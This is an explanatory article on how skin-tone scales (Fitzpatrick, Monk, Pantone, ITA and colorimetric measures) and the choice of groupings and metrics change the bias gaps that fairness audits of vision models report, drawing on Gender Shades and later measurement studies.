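# How the choice of skin-tone categories changes the bias that fairness audits of vision models find

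## What a fairness audit measures and why it needs categories

A fairness audit compares how well an AI system works for different groups of people. Many of the best-known audits test vision models, which interpret or produce images. Some of these models match faces, guess a person's gender, or sort photographs of moles into harmless and suspicious, while others draw pictures from written requests. A vision model can work well on average but badly for people with dark skin.

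A fairness audit compares groups of people, but skin colour varies continuously, so someone has to pick a scale, decide where one category ends and the next begins, and place each person in a category. The gap the audit finds depends partly on those decisions, and it can grow or shrink while the model and its outputs stay the same.

A fairness audit compares a model's results across groups because a high overall score can hide failure on one of them. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a test set with 90 images from group A and 10 from group B. A model that gets every A image right and every B image wrong is 90% accurate overall but useless to group B. The paper calls a comparison by group a "disaggregated evaluation" and avoids the word "audit", which in other industries means an official examination of procedures and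 documents as well as outputs. Many other researchers use "audit" for the test alone.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a classifier that labels photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign works for patients of every skin tone. The auditors first collect images whose correct labels they know, for example from biopsies. Their choice of images limits which problems they can find. Barocas and colleagues point out that poor lighting hurts face detection more for people with darker skin. An audit that uses only well-lit photographs will miss that gap.

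Next the auditors assign each person or image to a group. The groups and the rule for assigning people to them make up the category scheme. In the social sciences, a construct is the concept that a measurement is meant to capture, and an instrument is the procedure that turns the construct into a label or a number. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a guide that accompanies an open-source software library, gives teacher effectiveness as an example of a construct. Nobody can observe it directly, so people use students' exam results in its place. In the hospital's audit the construct is skin tone, and the instrument might be a nurse who compares each photograph with a card of printed swatches. A program that reads pixel colour would be a different instrument for the same construct.

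The auditors then run the model on every image and record its outputs. The model receives only the image, not its group label. Finally, the auditors compute a score for each group and summarize the differences between the scores in one or two numbers.

### Scores and gaps

Here are invented results for the hospital from three groups of 100 photographs. Each group has 40 malignant lesions and 60 benign ones.

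| | Light | Medium | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesions flagged (of 40) | 36 | 34 | 24 |
| Benign lesions flagged (of 60) | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 85% | 66% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 15% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Share of all lesions flagged | 42% | 43% | 42% |

Accuracy is the share of all images that the model classifies correctly. The false negative rate is the share of malignant lesions that it misses, and the false positive rate is the share of benign lesions that it flags as malignant. Missing a malignant lesion leaves a cancer untreated, and flagging a benign one sends a healthy patient for a needless biopsy.

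The max-min gap is the best group's score minus the worst group's. For accuracy, it is 90 − 66 = 24 percentage points. The equal opportunity difference compares true positive rates, the share of malignant lesions that the model catches, and is 90 − 60 = 30 points. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* defines the demographic parity difference as the highest selection rate minus the lowest. It compares only how often the model flags lesions, correctly or not, and is 43 − 42 = 1 point.

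The same outputs therefore yield a gap of 24 points, 30 points or 1 point, depending on the metric. The demographic parity gap is only 1 point because that metric does not account for whether predictions are correct. The model detects twelve fewer cancers in the dark group than in the light group but raises twelve more false alarms, and the two differences cancel out. Demographic parity is a poor choice for a cancer test that can be checked against biopsy results. It makes more sense when the auditor distrusts the recorded answers, as with hiring data that already reflect discrimination.

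Chance also affects the measured differences between groups. If each group has 40 malignant lesions, classifying one lesion differently changes that group's true positive rate by 2.5 percentage points. According to Fairlearn's guidance, finer categories usually mean smaller samples, and comparing more groups makes it more likely that one will look bad by chance. Barocas and colleagues therefore recommend methods that show the uncertainty, such as confidence intervals, over comparing scores alone.

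### Gender Shades

Skin type became a standard category in computer vision audits largely because of *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). Earlier tests had relied on race, ethnicity or proxies for them. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had used country of origin as a proxy for ethnicity in a report on gender classification, and none of the ten locations in the report was in Africa or the Caribbean.

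Buolamwini and Gebru preferred skin type to racial categories for several reasons. People within one racial category differ widely in appearance, so an auditor who tested only lighter-skinned Black faces would learn little about how a model performs on darker-skinned ones. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time. Finally, default camera settings expose lighter skin better, so skin tone itself could plausibly cause errors in software that works from photographs.

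Gender Shades first examined two existing collections of faces, IJB-A and Adience. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience, while darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% and 7.4%. Because of this imbalance, the study introduced its own collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, built from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden.

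Buolamwini and Gebru labelled skin using the Fitzpatrick scale, six types that dermatologists define by how skin burns and tans in the sun. They valued its scientific origins but acknowledged that it is skewed towards lighter skin and coarse for most of the world's population. A proper assessment would have needed a questionnaire and a spectrophotometer, a device that measures reflected light, but they had only photographs. Three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled the portraits, and a board-certified surgical dermatologist supplied the definitive types.

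They then merged types I to III into "lighter" (681 people) and types IV to VI into "darker" (589 people), because a type judged from a photograph can easily be off by one. After the merger, confusing V with VI doesn't change a person's group, but confusing III with IV still does. They had deliberately picked countries whose majority populations lie towards opposite ends of the scale, which should leave fewer people near the line between III and IV.

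In April and May 2017, "Gender Shades" tested three commercial gender classifiers, programs that label a face as male or female. The table gives the percentage of each group that the programs misclassified.

| Classifier | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
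| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The gap between IBM's highest and lowest group error rates was 34.4 percentage points. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker faces and 4.7% of lighter ones, but the whole difference came from women, and the program did slightly better on darker men than on lighter men. If the auditors had grouped people only by skin type, they would have missed this and could have seen a general weakness on darker skin.

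Any difference in quality between the African and European portraits is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which had consistent lighting and included both lighter and darker faces. All three programs again did worst on darker women, who accounted for all of Microsoft's errors on these portraits. Buolamwini and Gebru left open whether skin colour itself or something correlated with it was responsible.

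These numbers are out of date. Barocas and colleagues report that later work found the three companies had moved to address the disparities. One of the three later announced that it would stop developing face-based AI.

### How audits have changed

Other researchers soon began labelling skin tone, though not always carefully. *Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) reviewed 50 computer vision papers from 2017 to 2022 that labelled skin tone. Only nine described their labelling in detail, analysed its uncertainty and reported how many people had each tone. Of the other 41, eight did not name their scale and seven did not make clear who had done the labelling. Even the careful teams often grouped Fitzpatrick types into just two categories, "lighter" and "darker".

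In 2022 Google released the Monk Skin Tone scale, ten colour swatches designed with the sociologist Ellis Monk to cover a broader range of people. The scale has since spread to the test sets that auditors use, including FACET and Casual Conversations v2, whose licences forbid training models on them. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) added an open collection of 42,313 images of 3,564 people, with more of the very light and very dark tones that earlier sets lacked.

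The Fitzpatrick types are still in use. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) sorts faces into the six types and merges them into three pairs.

Auditors also examine models that generate images. A generated face has no correct label to compare it with, so auditors count who appears instead of computing an error rate. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) analyzed 3,200 images from two commercial generators, made with prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". A face-analysis program classified more than 96% of them as white. Nearly 90% of the images from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 matched Fitzpatrick types I and II, while those from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image extended well into types III and IV.

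### Colour as three numbers

To match images to a skin-tone scale automatically, researchers usually convert the images' colours to CIELAB. A digital photograph stores each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue, but the same numerical step in these amounts can look large in one part of the range and barely visible in another. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE) introduced CIELAB in 1976 to make numerical distance match visible difference more closely.

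CIELAB describes a colour with three coordinates. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The coordinate a* runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and b* runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). A neutral grey has zero for both a* and b*. The basic measure of the difference between two colours is the ordinary straight-line distance between them:

ΔE = √((ΔL*)² + (Δa*)² + (Δb*)²)

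A patch of skin with L* = 60, a* = 12 and b* = 18 is 15 units from a patch at (45, 12, 18), which is darker but otherwise the same. It is √(0 + 36 + 64) = 10 units from a patch at (60, 18, 26), which is equally light but redder and yellower. An auditor who compared only L* would call the first and third patches identical.

For each generated face, Balestri extracted a representative skin colour in CIELAB and assigned the image to the nearest reference colour on the Monk scale, the Fitzpatrick scale and a third scale called PERLA. The same measurement can therefore be used with several category schemes. Other programs reduce the coordinates to one number, such as the individual typology angle, which Matias and colleagues criticise because its formula uses L* and b* but not a*. All these methods measure pixels, so they capture apparent skin colour, which lighting and the camera affect.

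### Where the choices enter

Auditors make their most basic choice before they collect any labels, when they decide which construct they care about. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, faced this choice when they tried to make image generators produce a more varied set of people. They wrote prompts with racial and ethnic labels, since labour statistics use those categories, but they evaluated the pictures by skin tone, because tone is visible in an image and race cannot be read reliably from appearance. They therefore made no claim about the racial make-up of their pictures. But as Barocas and colleagues observe, some of the most disadvantaged groups in society are defined by race and gender, and an audit of a visible property makes it hard to conclude anything about them.

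A scale with many steps can still produce few usable groups. *Envisage* (2026), which presents a system for previewing the results of nose surgery, reports scores by Monk tone. An automated classifier assigned a tone with confidence to only 65 of the 91 cases. Tones 5 and 6 accounted for 58 of those 65, and five of the ten tones had no cases. Scores on one measure, facial similarity, were lower at tone 7, but that group had four cases, too few to support a firm claim. The classifier assigned the labels here, as the dermatologist did in *Gender Shades*, and a different labeller might have grouped the cases differently.

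The number of groups can matter as much as the scale. In the hospital example, merging the medium and dark groups cuts the accuracy gap from 24 points to 14.5, while merging light and medium cuts it only to 21.5. The gap also depends on the grouping in real models. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of neural network on two collections of lesion images. For the same models, the accuracy gap averaged 10.4 points with three skin-tone groups and 16.6 with six. Some researchers choose the groups later. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) starts with continuous colour values for 84,602 photographs of women and then looks for a way to divide them.

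Even when the groups stay the same, the choice of summary statistic can change which system appears more biased. In *Gender Shades*, IBM misclassified 22.4% of darker faces and 3.2% of lighter ones, while Microsoft misclassified 12.9% and 0.7%. IBM had the largest skin-type gap in the study when measured as a difference, at 19.2 percentage points compared with Microsoft's 12.2. But Microsoft's gap was larger than IBM's when measured as a ratio, because its error rate was about eighteen times as high for darker faces as for lighter ones, compared with seven times for IBM.

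## What each skin-tone scale measures

### Fitzpatrick skin type

The Fitzpatrick scale, which Buolamwini and Gebru used to label their portraits, began as a way to set doses of ultraviolet light. In the 1970s dermatologists started treating psoriasis by giving patients methoxsalen, a drug that makes skin more sensitive to light, and then exposing them to ultraviolet lamps. Fitzpatrick (1988) recalled that the first doses were too high and caused toxic reactions. Dermatologists could not predict from hair and eye colour alone how much light a white patient would tolerate.

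In 1975 Thomas Fitzpatrick, a dermatologist at Harvard, devised a questionnaire for "persons with white skin" (Vasudevan et al., 2024, *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies*). It did not ask about skin colour. People graded how badly they had burned 24 hours after their first unprotected sun exposure of the early summer, and how well they had tanned after seven days (Del Bino et al., 2018, *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity and Its Consequences*). Their answers placed them in one of four types, from I, which burns most and tans least, to IV.

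By 1988 Fitzpatrick had expanded the scale to six types by adding V for brown skin and VI for black skin. Del Bino and colleagues point out that the first four types are based on how the skin reacts to sunlight, while V and VI are based on pigmentation or ethnic origin.

Clinicians now often describe all six types by burning and tanning. For *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (Weir and colleagues, 2025), dermatologists asked patients how they would burn and tan after an hour outdoors without sunscreen, and sorted the answers like this:

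| Type | Reaction to the sun |
|---|---|
| I | Always burns, does not tan |
| II | Burns easily, tans poorly |
| III | Tans after an initial burn |
| IV | Burns minimally, tans easily |
| V | Rarely burns, tans darkly and easily |
| VI | Never burns, always tans darkly |

None of these descriptions mentions a colour. *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research* (Weir and colleagues, 2024) reports that many researchers use the types as a proxy for skin colour, even though the types correlate poorly with colour measurements.

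Computer vision researchers usually don't use the questionnaire. A photograph doesn't show how someone's skin reacts to the sun, so labellers go by how dark the skin looks. For *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, Groh and colleagues (2021) had a team assign Fitzpatrick types to images from two online dermatology atlases. *The CHROMA FIT Dataset* (Pangelinan and colleagues, 2024) reports that reviewers with no special training in classifying skin tone assigned the types in many collections of face photographs.

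The six Fitzpatrick types have no official colours, so reviewers can choose from several colour charts. Two audits that both report results for "Fitzpatrick type V" may therefore have used different shades, and a third may have used a questionnaire about sunburn instead. Only the questionnaire measures what Fitzpatrick set out to measure, which is how skin reacts to the sun.

### The Monk Skin Tone scale

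Ellis Monk studies colourism, which is discrimination by shade of skin, often among people of the same race. He told Reuters, in *Google unveils new 10-shade skin tone scale to test AI for bias* (2022), that the Fitzpatrick scale is great for classifying differences among lighter skin, but that most people are darker. To use his own scale, a labeller looks at a person or a picture and picks the closest of ten colours, without asking any questions.

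The scale comes as spheres for labelling, shaded to look more like a lit face, and as flat swatches for researchers who need exact colour values. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023), which Monk co-wrote with researchers at Google, aims for labels that match how people see one another's skin tone, rather than labels that record the exact colour of a patch of skin.

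Monk limited his scale to ten tones because, as he explains in Simon's *Lives saved by sociologist's fix for skin tone bias*, people can use a subjective scale consistently only up to about ten points. The von Luschan scale, which anthropologists once used, has 36 glass tiles, and some neighbouring tiles are so alike that an observer can hardly tell them apart.

Google publishes the exact colour values of the ten swatches, but it is much less clear where they came from. The Harvard Gazette's *Teaching algorithms about skin tones* (2022) credits extensive fieldwork on skin tone and colourism in the United States and Brazil, and Reuters reported that Monk curated the tones with Photoshop and other digital art tools. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, write that the method behind the ten colours is not publicly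 known. Cheng (2024), in *Monastic Color Reproduction*, could not establish whether anyone had measured people with optical instruments to choose them.

An outsider therefore can't check why the swatches lie where they do. They are also unevenly spaced. Cheng calculated the colour difference (ΔE) between neighbours and found that tones 1 and 2 are only 2.7 units apart, while tones 5 and 6 are 23.4 apart. Tone 3 is slightly lighter than tone 2, so the scale doesn't run strictly from light to dark. An auditor who treats the tones as equal steps, for example by averaging them, will get a misleading number.

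The ends of the scale are also hard to print, because tone 1 is lighter than ordinary copier paper and tone 10 is darker than the black-out tape used in darkrooms. Cheng printed an accurate chart with a consumer inkjet printer and glossy paper, but only after matching the colours with purpose-built software. A chart printed directly from the published values may not show the scale's actual colours.

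### Pantone swatches and colorimeters

Pantone, whose colour codes designers and printers use, offers a finer set of swatches. Its SkinTone Guide is based on measurements of thousands of people's skin, according to ArtCenter's *SkinTone Guide 201*. The current edition has 138 swatches. Each code gives a hue from 1 to 5, an undertone (Y for yellow or R for red) and a lightness from 01, the lightest, to 15. Swatch 1Y01, for instance, is very light with a yellow undertone. Unlike the Monk scale, the guide lets a user record that two people's skin is equally light but differs in hue or undertone.

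However, lighting can change which swatch matches a person's skin. In *Unifying the spectrum*, Bernat, Bromberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much light the swatches reflect at each wavelength. The curve for human skin tapers off beyond about 620 nanometres, at the red end of the spectrum, but the curves for many swatches keep rising. Such a swatch can match a person's skin in daylight but look quite different from it under a warm bulb, which gives off more red light. Because of this mismatch, called metameric failure, two clinicians who assess the same patient under different lamps could pick different swatches even if both match carefully.

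A colorimeter avoids the problem by using its own light, and pressing it against the skin shuts out the light in the room. The colorimeter that Cook and colleagues used illuminates a patch of 7 square millimetres with two white diodes and records the reflected colour, which software converts to CIELAB. They calibrated it twice a day against a white plate. A spectrophotometer works similarly but measures reflected light wavelength by wavelength.

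These devices are very consistent. When Lipnick, Chen and colleagues (2026) took three readings in a row at each spot for *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity in research cohorts*, the spectrophotometer's forehead readings differed by an average ΔE of only 0.6. Skin color varies more than that across a person's body. Cook and colleagues found an average difference of 3.5 units between a person's right and left temples, and sun-exposed skin is darker than protected skin. Even with a perfect colorimeter, an auditor must therefore choose where on the body to measure.

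Instruments can also give wrong readings without anyone noticing. In the study by Lipnick and colleagues, spectrophotometer readings of some returning participants' skin colour changed considerably between visits, while their labels on the coarser Monk scale stayed the same. The team traced the discrepancy to a wrongly set switch on the spectrophotometer, discarded the affected readings and called the participants back.

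### The individual typology angle

The individual typology angle, or ITA, turns the lightness and yellowness of a colorimeter reading into a single number:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

The individual typology angle (ITA) is measured on a graph with b* on the horizontal axis and L* on the vertical axis. It is the angle between the horizontal and the line from the point b* = 0, L* = 50 to the point for the person's skin. Skin lighter than L* = 50 has a positive angle, and darker skin has a negative one. Cook and colleagues object that the choice of 50 has no theoretical support.

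ITA is continuous, but researchers usually cut it into classes. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, used this widespread table:

| Class | ITA |
|---|---|
| Very light | 55° or more |
| Light | 41° to 55° |
| Intermediate | 28° to 41° |
| Tan | 10° to 28° |
| Brown | −30° to 10° |
| Dark | Below −30° |

For a person with L* = 45 and b* = 15, the fraction is (45 − 50) / 15 = −0.33 and the ITA is about −18°. In the table above, this person is "brown", the second-darkest class. But in another common table, the darkest type covers everyone at or below 10°, including this person.

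The choice between the tables changes which group many people fall into. Martin and colleagues measured 903 intensive-care patients in England, deliberately including many with darker skin. They classed 305 as brown and 150 as dark, so their darkest group held 17% of the patients. The table that stops at 10° would combine these two groups, putting 455 patients, or half the total, in the darkest group. An error rate for "the darkest group" would therefore describe very different sets of patients depending on the table. Martin and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using the classes for description and treating ITA as a continuous number in their statistical models.

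The ITA cut-offs reflect the people on whom researchers developed them. Bernat and colleagues trace ITA to work on how Caucasian skin tans. According to Lipnick and colleagues, the studies behind the usual classes measured sun-protected skin on the backs of mostly light-skinned volunteers. The resulting classes divide light skin more finely than dark skin. The light and intermediate classes are 14° and 13° wide, while the brown class is 40° wide. Among Lipnick and colleagues' own participants, the dark class ranged from −30° to −76°.

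Lipnick and colleagues propose splitting the brown class at −10° and the dark class at −50°, which gives eight classes. A person at −18° would then be "intermediate dark", with two darker classes remaining. They kept the old boundaries for lighter skin so that new studies remain comparable with earlier ones, and because earlier research had linked those classes to the amount of melanin in the skin.

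Because ITA leaves out a*, two people with the same L* and b* get the same angle even if one has much redder skin. Bernat and colleagues found that Caucasian and Asian people of similar lightness differ mainly in how red or yellow their skin is, so their ITA values overlap. Hue angle, which uses a* and b*, captures that difference.

Because the ITA formula divides by b*, yellowness can move a person from one class to another without any change in lightness. Above L* = 50, yellower skin counts as darker. With L* at 60, skin with a b* of 18 has an ITA of 29° and counts as intermediate, but skin with a b* of 26 has an ITA of 21° and counts as tan. Below L* = 50, the effect reverses. With L* at 40, a b* of 10 gives −45°, which is dark, while a b* of 20 gives −27°, which is brown. An auditor who treats ITA as a measure of lightness alone will therefore rank some people in the wrong order.

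### How well the scales match measured skin

Bernat and colleagues compared the major scales with the International Skin Spectra Archive, which holds 15,256 measurements of reflected light from 2,113 people in eight countries. They plotted the forehead readings by lightness, hue and strength of colour, then overlaid each scale's colours.

Few scales matched the archive well. Only three of the ten Monk tones were close. The Fitzpatrick scale has no official colours, so Bernat and colleagues picked one representative chart. Its types I and II were lighter than anyone in the archive. Types I to IV were about 10 units of lightness apart, but V and VI were about 30 apart, which leaves a wide range of dark skin without a nearby colour. Two recent scales built from skin measurements matched best, including Cook and colleagues' Colorimetric Skin Tone scale.

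The comparison is more convincing for light skin than for dark. The archive's participants came from China, Iraq, Japan, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Thailand and the United Kingdom. None were recruited in sub-Saharan Africa or the Americas, but Monk designed his scale with the United States and Brazil in mind. If a dark swatch has no counterpart in the archive, the swatch may be unrealistic, or the archive may lack people with that skin colour. Cheng also found that the Monk colours fit measured skin poorly, but those 3,840 measurements came from Caucasian, Chinese, Kurdish and Thai people, so the poor fit may also reflect who was measured.

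Lipnick and colleagues' measurements from San Francisco are useful here because many of their participants had dark skin. Staff matched each participant's forehead to a Monk tone and measured its ITA. The table compares the median ITA of the people matched to each tone with the ITA of that tone's swatch, calculated from the colour values Cheng lists.

| Monk tone | L* of swatch | b* of swatch | ITA of swatch | Median ITA of people given this tone |
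|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.2 | 5.4 | 83° | 50° |
| 2 | 92.3 | 7.3 | 80° | 43° |
| 3 | 93.1 | 14.2 | 72° | 41° |
| 4 | 87.6 | 17.7 | 65° | 33° |
| 5 | 77.9 | 23.1 | 50° | 25° |
| 6 | 55.1 | 26.7 | 11° | 13° |
| 7 | 42.5 | 20.5 | −20° | −13° |
| 8 | 30.7 | 13.3 | −55° | −44° |
| 9 | 21.1 | 6.0 | −78° | −58° |
| 10 | 14.6 | 3.5 | −84° | −73° |

The medians fall steadily from tone 1 to tone 10, so the labels put people in roughly the right order. But the five lightest swatches are lighter than the people assigned to them by 25° or more, and the dark swatches are too dark by a smaller amount. Staff seem to have used the swatches as a rough guide rather than as exact matches. A forehead with an ITA of 33° is typical of people whom the staff placed in tone 4, but software that assigns each image to the swatch with the nearest published colour values might well put it in tone 5 or 6.

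In *Raising the standard for skin tone labels*, Diamantidis, Ingvar and colleagues tested whether Monk or Fitzpatrick labels follow measured skin colour more closely. They studied 517 adults, born in 44 countries, at dermatology clinics in Rotterdam. One of three trained investigators gave each participant a Monk tone and a Fitzpatrick type. The participants then rated themselves on both scales without seeing the investigator's answer. The measure of colour was the ITA, taken from a spectrophotometer reading of the forearm.

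The Monk labels correlated more strongly with ITA, especially when participants rated themselves. Participants and investigators also agreed more often on the Monk scale, with a weighted kappa of 0.91, compared with 0.76 for Fitzpatrick. Weighted kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises large disagreements most. These results are partly to be expected, since ITA measures colour and the Fitzpatrick questions are about sunburn. People also have to answer those questions from memory, whereas they can look at their skin to judge its colour.

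Neither scale sorted people into groups with distinct ITA values. ITA had an average standard deviation of 11.8° within a Monk tone and 13.7° within a Fitzpatrick type. That is a small improvement, since the Monk scale has four more categories and finer categories should narrow the spread by themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance on pulse oximeters merges the Monk tones into three groups, 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10. Even then, 67% of the middle group still overlapped in ITA with the lightest group and 63% with the darkest.

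### Who counts as dark

An audit often needs to know only whether a person has dark skin, and even this depends on the method. The San Francisco study recruited 789 people (637 intensive-care patients and 152 healthy volunteers). Lipnick and colleagues sorted them into light, medium and dark by several methods. For the Fitzpatrick scale, staff compared each person with a six-colour chart of the kind found online.

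| Definition of "dark" | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick types V and VI, judged by eye | 26% |
| Self-identified as Black or African American | 23% |
| Monk tones 8 to 10 | 16% |
| ITA below −30° | 14% |
| ITA below −50° | 7% |

The largest share is almost four times the smallest. Not everyone had every measurement (641 people had a Monk tone and 750 had an ITA), but missing data can hardly explain a difference this large. If a manufacturer had promised to test its device on a group in which at least 15% of people had dark skin, this group would meet that target by the Fitzpatrick chart and the Monk scale, but not by either ITA threshold.

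Individuals' classifications also differed between methods. Of the people in the Fitzpatrick chart's dark group, 41% were medium on the Monk scale, and only 51% had an ITA below −30°. The Monk scale came closer to the ITA definition of dark skin, with 77% of the people in tones 8 to 10 below −30°. Race could not substitute for measurement because the ITA ranges of racial groups overlapped. Participants who identified as Black or African American had ITAs from −76° to 39°, and those who identified as White ranged from −32° to 59°.

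Diamantidis and colleagues report a similar pattern in the Rotterdam clinics. Of their participants, 28% had Fitzpatrick types V or VI, but only 13% had Monk tones 8 to 10. Types I or II made up 29%, while Monk tones 1 to 4 made up 54%. Switching from Fitzpatrick to Monk would nearly double the lightest group and halve the darkest among the same participants.

Some of the difference between the scales' results comes from where researchers draw the lines between groups, not from the scales themselves. Lipnick and colleagues counted Monk tone 4 as medium, but the US Food and Drug Administration's draft grouping puts it in the lightest group. If they had counted only Fitzpatrick type VI as dark, the share of people classed as dark on the Fitzpatrick scale would have fallen from 26% to 16%, the same as on the Monk scale. The two dark groups could still contain different people.

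Classification also depends on which part of the body is measured. By the −30° threshold, 13.6% of participants counted as dark when measured on the forehead, 5.1% on the inner upper arm and 0.7% on the palm side of the fingertip. The most relevant site depends on the system being tested, since pulse oximeters shine light through a finger and face-recognition software uses images that include the forehead.

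### Feeling represented and matching colour

Google's case for the Monk scale relies largely on how inclusive people find it. In *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?* (2024), Heldreth, Monk and colleagues surveyed 2,214 people in the United States about three scales: Fitzpatrick, Monk, and the 40 shades of the make-up brand Fenty Beauty. People found the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than the other two, especially women, people of colour and people with darker skin. The survey found no statistically meaningful difference in how inclusive people considered Monk's 10 colours and Fenty's 40.

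The researchers detected no difference in inclusiveness between the ten-shade and forty-shade scales, though this doesn't prove that the two are equally inclusive. The result is useful to anyone labeling thousands of pictures, because picking reliably from ten shades is much easier than picking from forty. Monk, who developed the ten-shade scale, was one of the researchers, so an independent repeat of the survey would be worthwhile.

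The survey didn't test whether the colours people chose matched their skin. Google's *A closer look at the research* (2022) quotes Courtney Heldreth, a social psychologist at the company, on looking for the "subjective moment where people can see their skin tone on the scale". Monk says in the same article that the point is "not just about this precise numeric value of skin tone".

A scale can make people feel represented without matching their skin colour accurately, and vice versa. Someone whose skin lies halfway between Monk tones 5 and 6 is nearly 12 units of colour difference from both, over three times the average difference between a person's two temples. Neither swatch is an accurate match, but this person may still feel well represented because the scale includes both lighter and darker tones. A designer could also place ten swatches very close to the skin colours of most people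 in a mainly light-skinned country. The average error would be small, but the darkest-skinned people there would find no swatch close to their own skin colour.

The property an auditor needs to measure depends on the suspected cause of the failure. Susanna Ricco, a Google engineer quoted in the same article, distinguishes the physics of how a sensor responds to skin from the social side, where skin tone correlates with different life experiences. If a camera records too little light from dark skin, measured colour is more useful. If a model has learned from captions or hiring decisions in which people treated darker-looking people worse, perceived tone may explain more, even where it differs from a colorimeter reading.

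## How people assign skin-tone labels

A labeller assigns a Monk tone to a photographed face by choosing a part of the face to judge, allowing for shadow and the colour of the light, and finding the closest of ten swatches. Labellers can differ at each step. Their answers also shift with things other than the skin, such as the background behind the swatches or the race they perceive in the face. Cook and colleagues measured these shifts in two large experiments by comparing people's ratings with colorimeter readings.

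### Rating one's own skin

In an experiment by Cook and colleagues, volunteers rated their own skin tone, so the ratings did not depend on a camera. The researchers recruited 1,857 people and analysed data from 1,747, excluding the others mostly because their groups were too small to compare. Volunteers picked the colour closest to their skin on each of two scales shown on a tablet, and chose a Fitzpatrick type from written descriptions.

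The two colour scales were the Monk scale and the Colorimetric Skin Tone scale, which the team had built from 2,517 earlier colorimeter readings of faces. The latter's ten colours are evenly spaced in lightness from L* 20 to L* 70, and each has the typical hue and strength of colour for skin of that lightness.

For each scale, the team fitted a regression, which estimates how ratings change with one factor while the others stay fixed. They then expressed each effect in L* units, as the difference in measured lightness that would change a rating by the same amount.

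| Self-ratings | Fitzpatrick | Monk | Colorimetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness difference worth one step (L*) | 14.7 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Shift from a white background instead of grey (L*) | not tested | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Gap between White and Black volunteers with the same measured skin (L*) | 4.7 | 8.6 | 6.0 |
| The same gap in scale steps | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Variation in ratings that the formula explains | 30% | 57% | 61% |

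The volunteers' skin ranged in lightness from about L* 30 to L* 70. Across that range, lightness alone changes a self-rating by 2.7 Fitzpatrick types, 5.4 Monk tones or 8.1 Colorimetric tones. The Colorimetric scale therefore separates people most finely, but much of this is due to the range of colours it covers. Monk's swatches span almost 80 units of lightness and include tones lighter and darker than any of the volunteers' skin, so the same people will use fewer of them. The Monk and Colorimetric formulas explain nearly the same share of the variation in ratings.

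People chose lighter swatches when the background was white instead of grey, a shift of about one step on the Colorimetric scale. A colour looks darker against a bright background, so a swatch has to be lighter to appear to match. Ratings also differed by nearly 3 L* units between the two test sites, perhaps because of the room lighting.

Even people's preferences between the scales depended on the background. Against grey, volunteers in every racial group more often said that the Colorimetric scale matched their skin better. Asian, Hispanic and White volunteers favoured Monk's scale when the background was white. The Colorimetric swatches were also closer to the colorimeter readings, but Cook and colleagues had designed them from readings of the same kind, which gave their scale an advantage in this test.

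White volunteers rated themselves lighter than Black volunteers with the same measured skin lightness (L*). The gap was about 1.2 steps on both colour scales. It was larger in L* units on the Monk scale only because each Monk step covers a larger difference in lightness.

### Rating a face in a photograph

The other experiment is closer to how researchers label a collection of images. Cook and colleagues recruited 1,645 volunteers and kept 1,523, who rated photographs of eight people on either the Monk or the Colorimetric scale, against a grey background. The eight were two Black men, two Black women, two White men and two White women, with one person in each pair lighter-skinned than the other. Three cameras photographed each person on the same day, and each rater saw one randomly chosen photograph of each person.

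People who rate skin tone from photographs seem to notice when a picture is underexposed and correct for most of the error. One camera produced faces almost 23 L* units darker than another did, but the ratings of the two sets of photographs differed by the equivalent of only 5 to 6 units.

Raters did much worse with race. At the same measured lightness, they placed White subjects 2.1 tones lighter than Black subjects on the Monk scale and 2.2 tones lighter on the Colorimetric scale. These shifts convert to 17.6 and 13.3 L* units, at least a third of the range of skin lightness among the volunteers in the self-rating experiment. As with the self-ratings, the difference between the scales comes from the conversion to L*.

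These estimates are based on ratings of eight faces. The formula fits six numbers to those eight people: a starting value and one weight each for lightness, hue, strength of colour, race and gender. The confidence intervals are narrow because there are about 12,000 ratings, but those ratings can't show whether another eight faces would give the same result.

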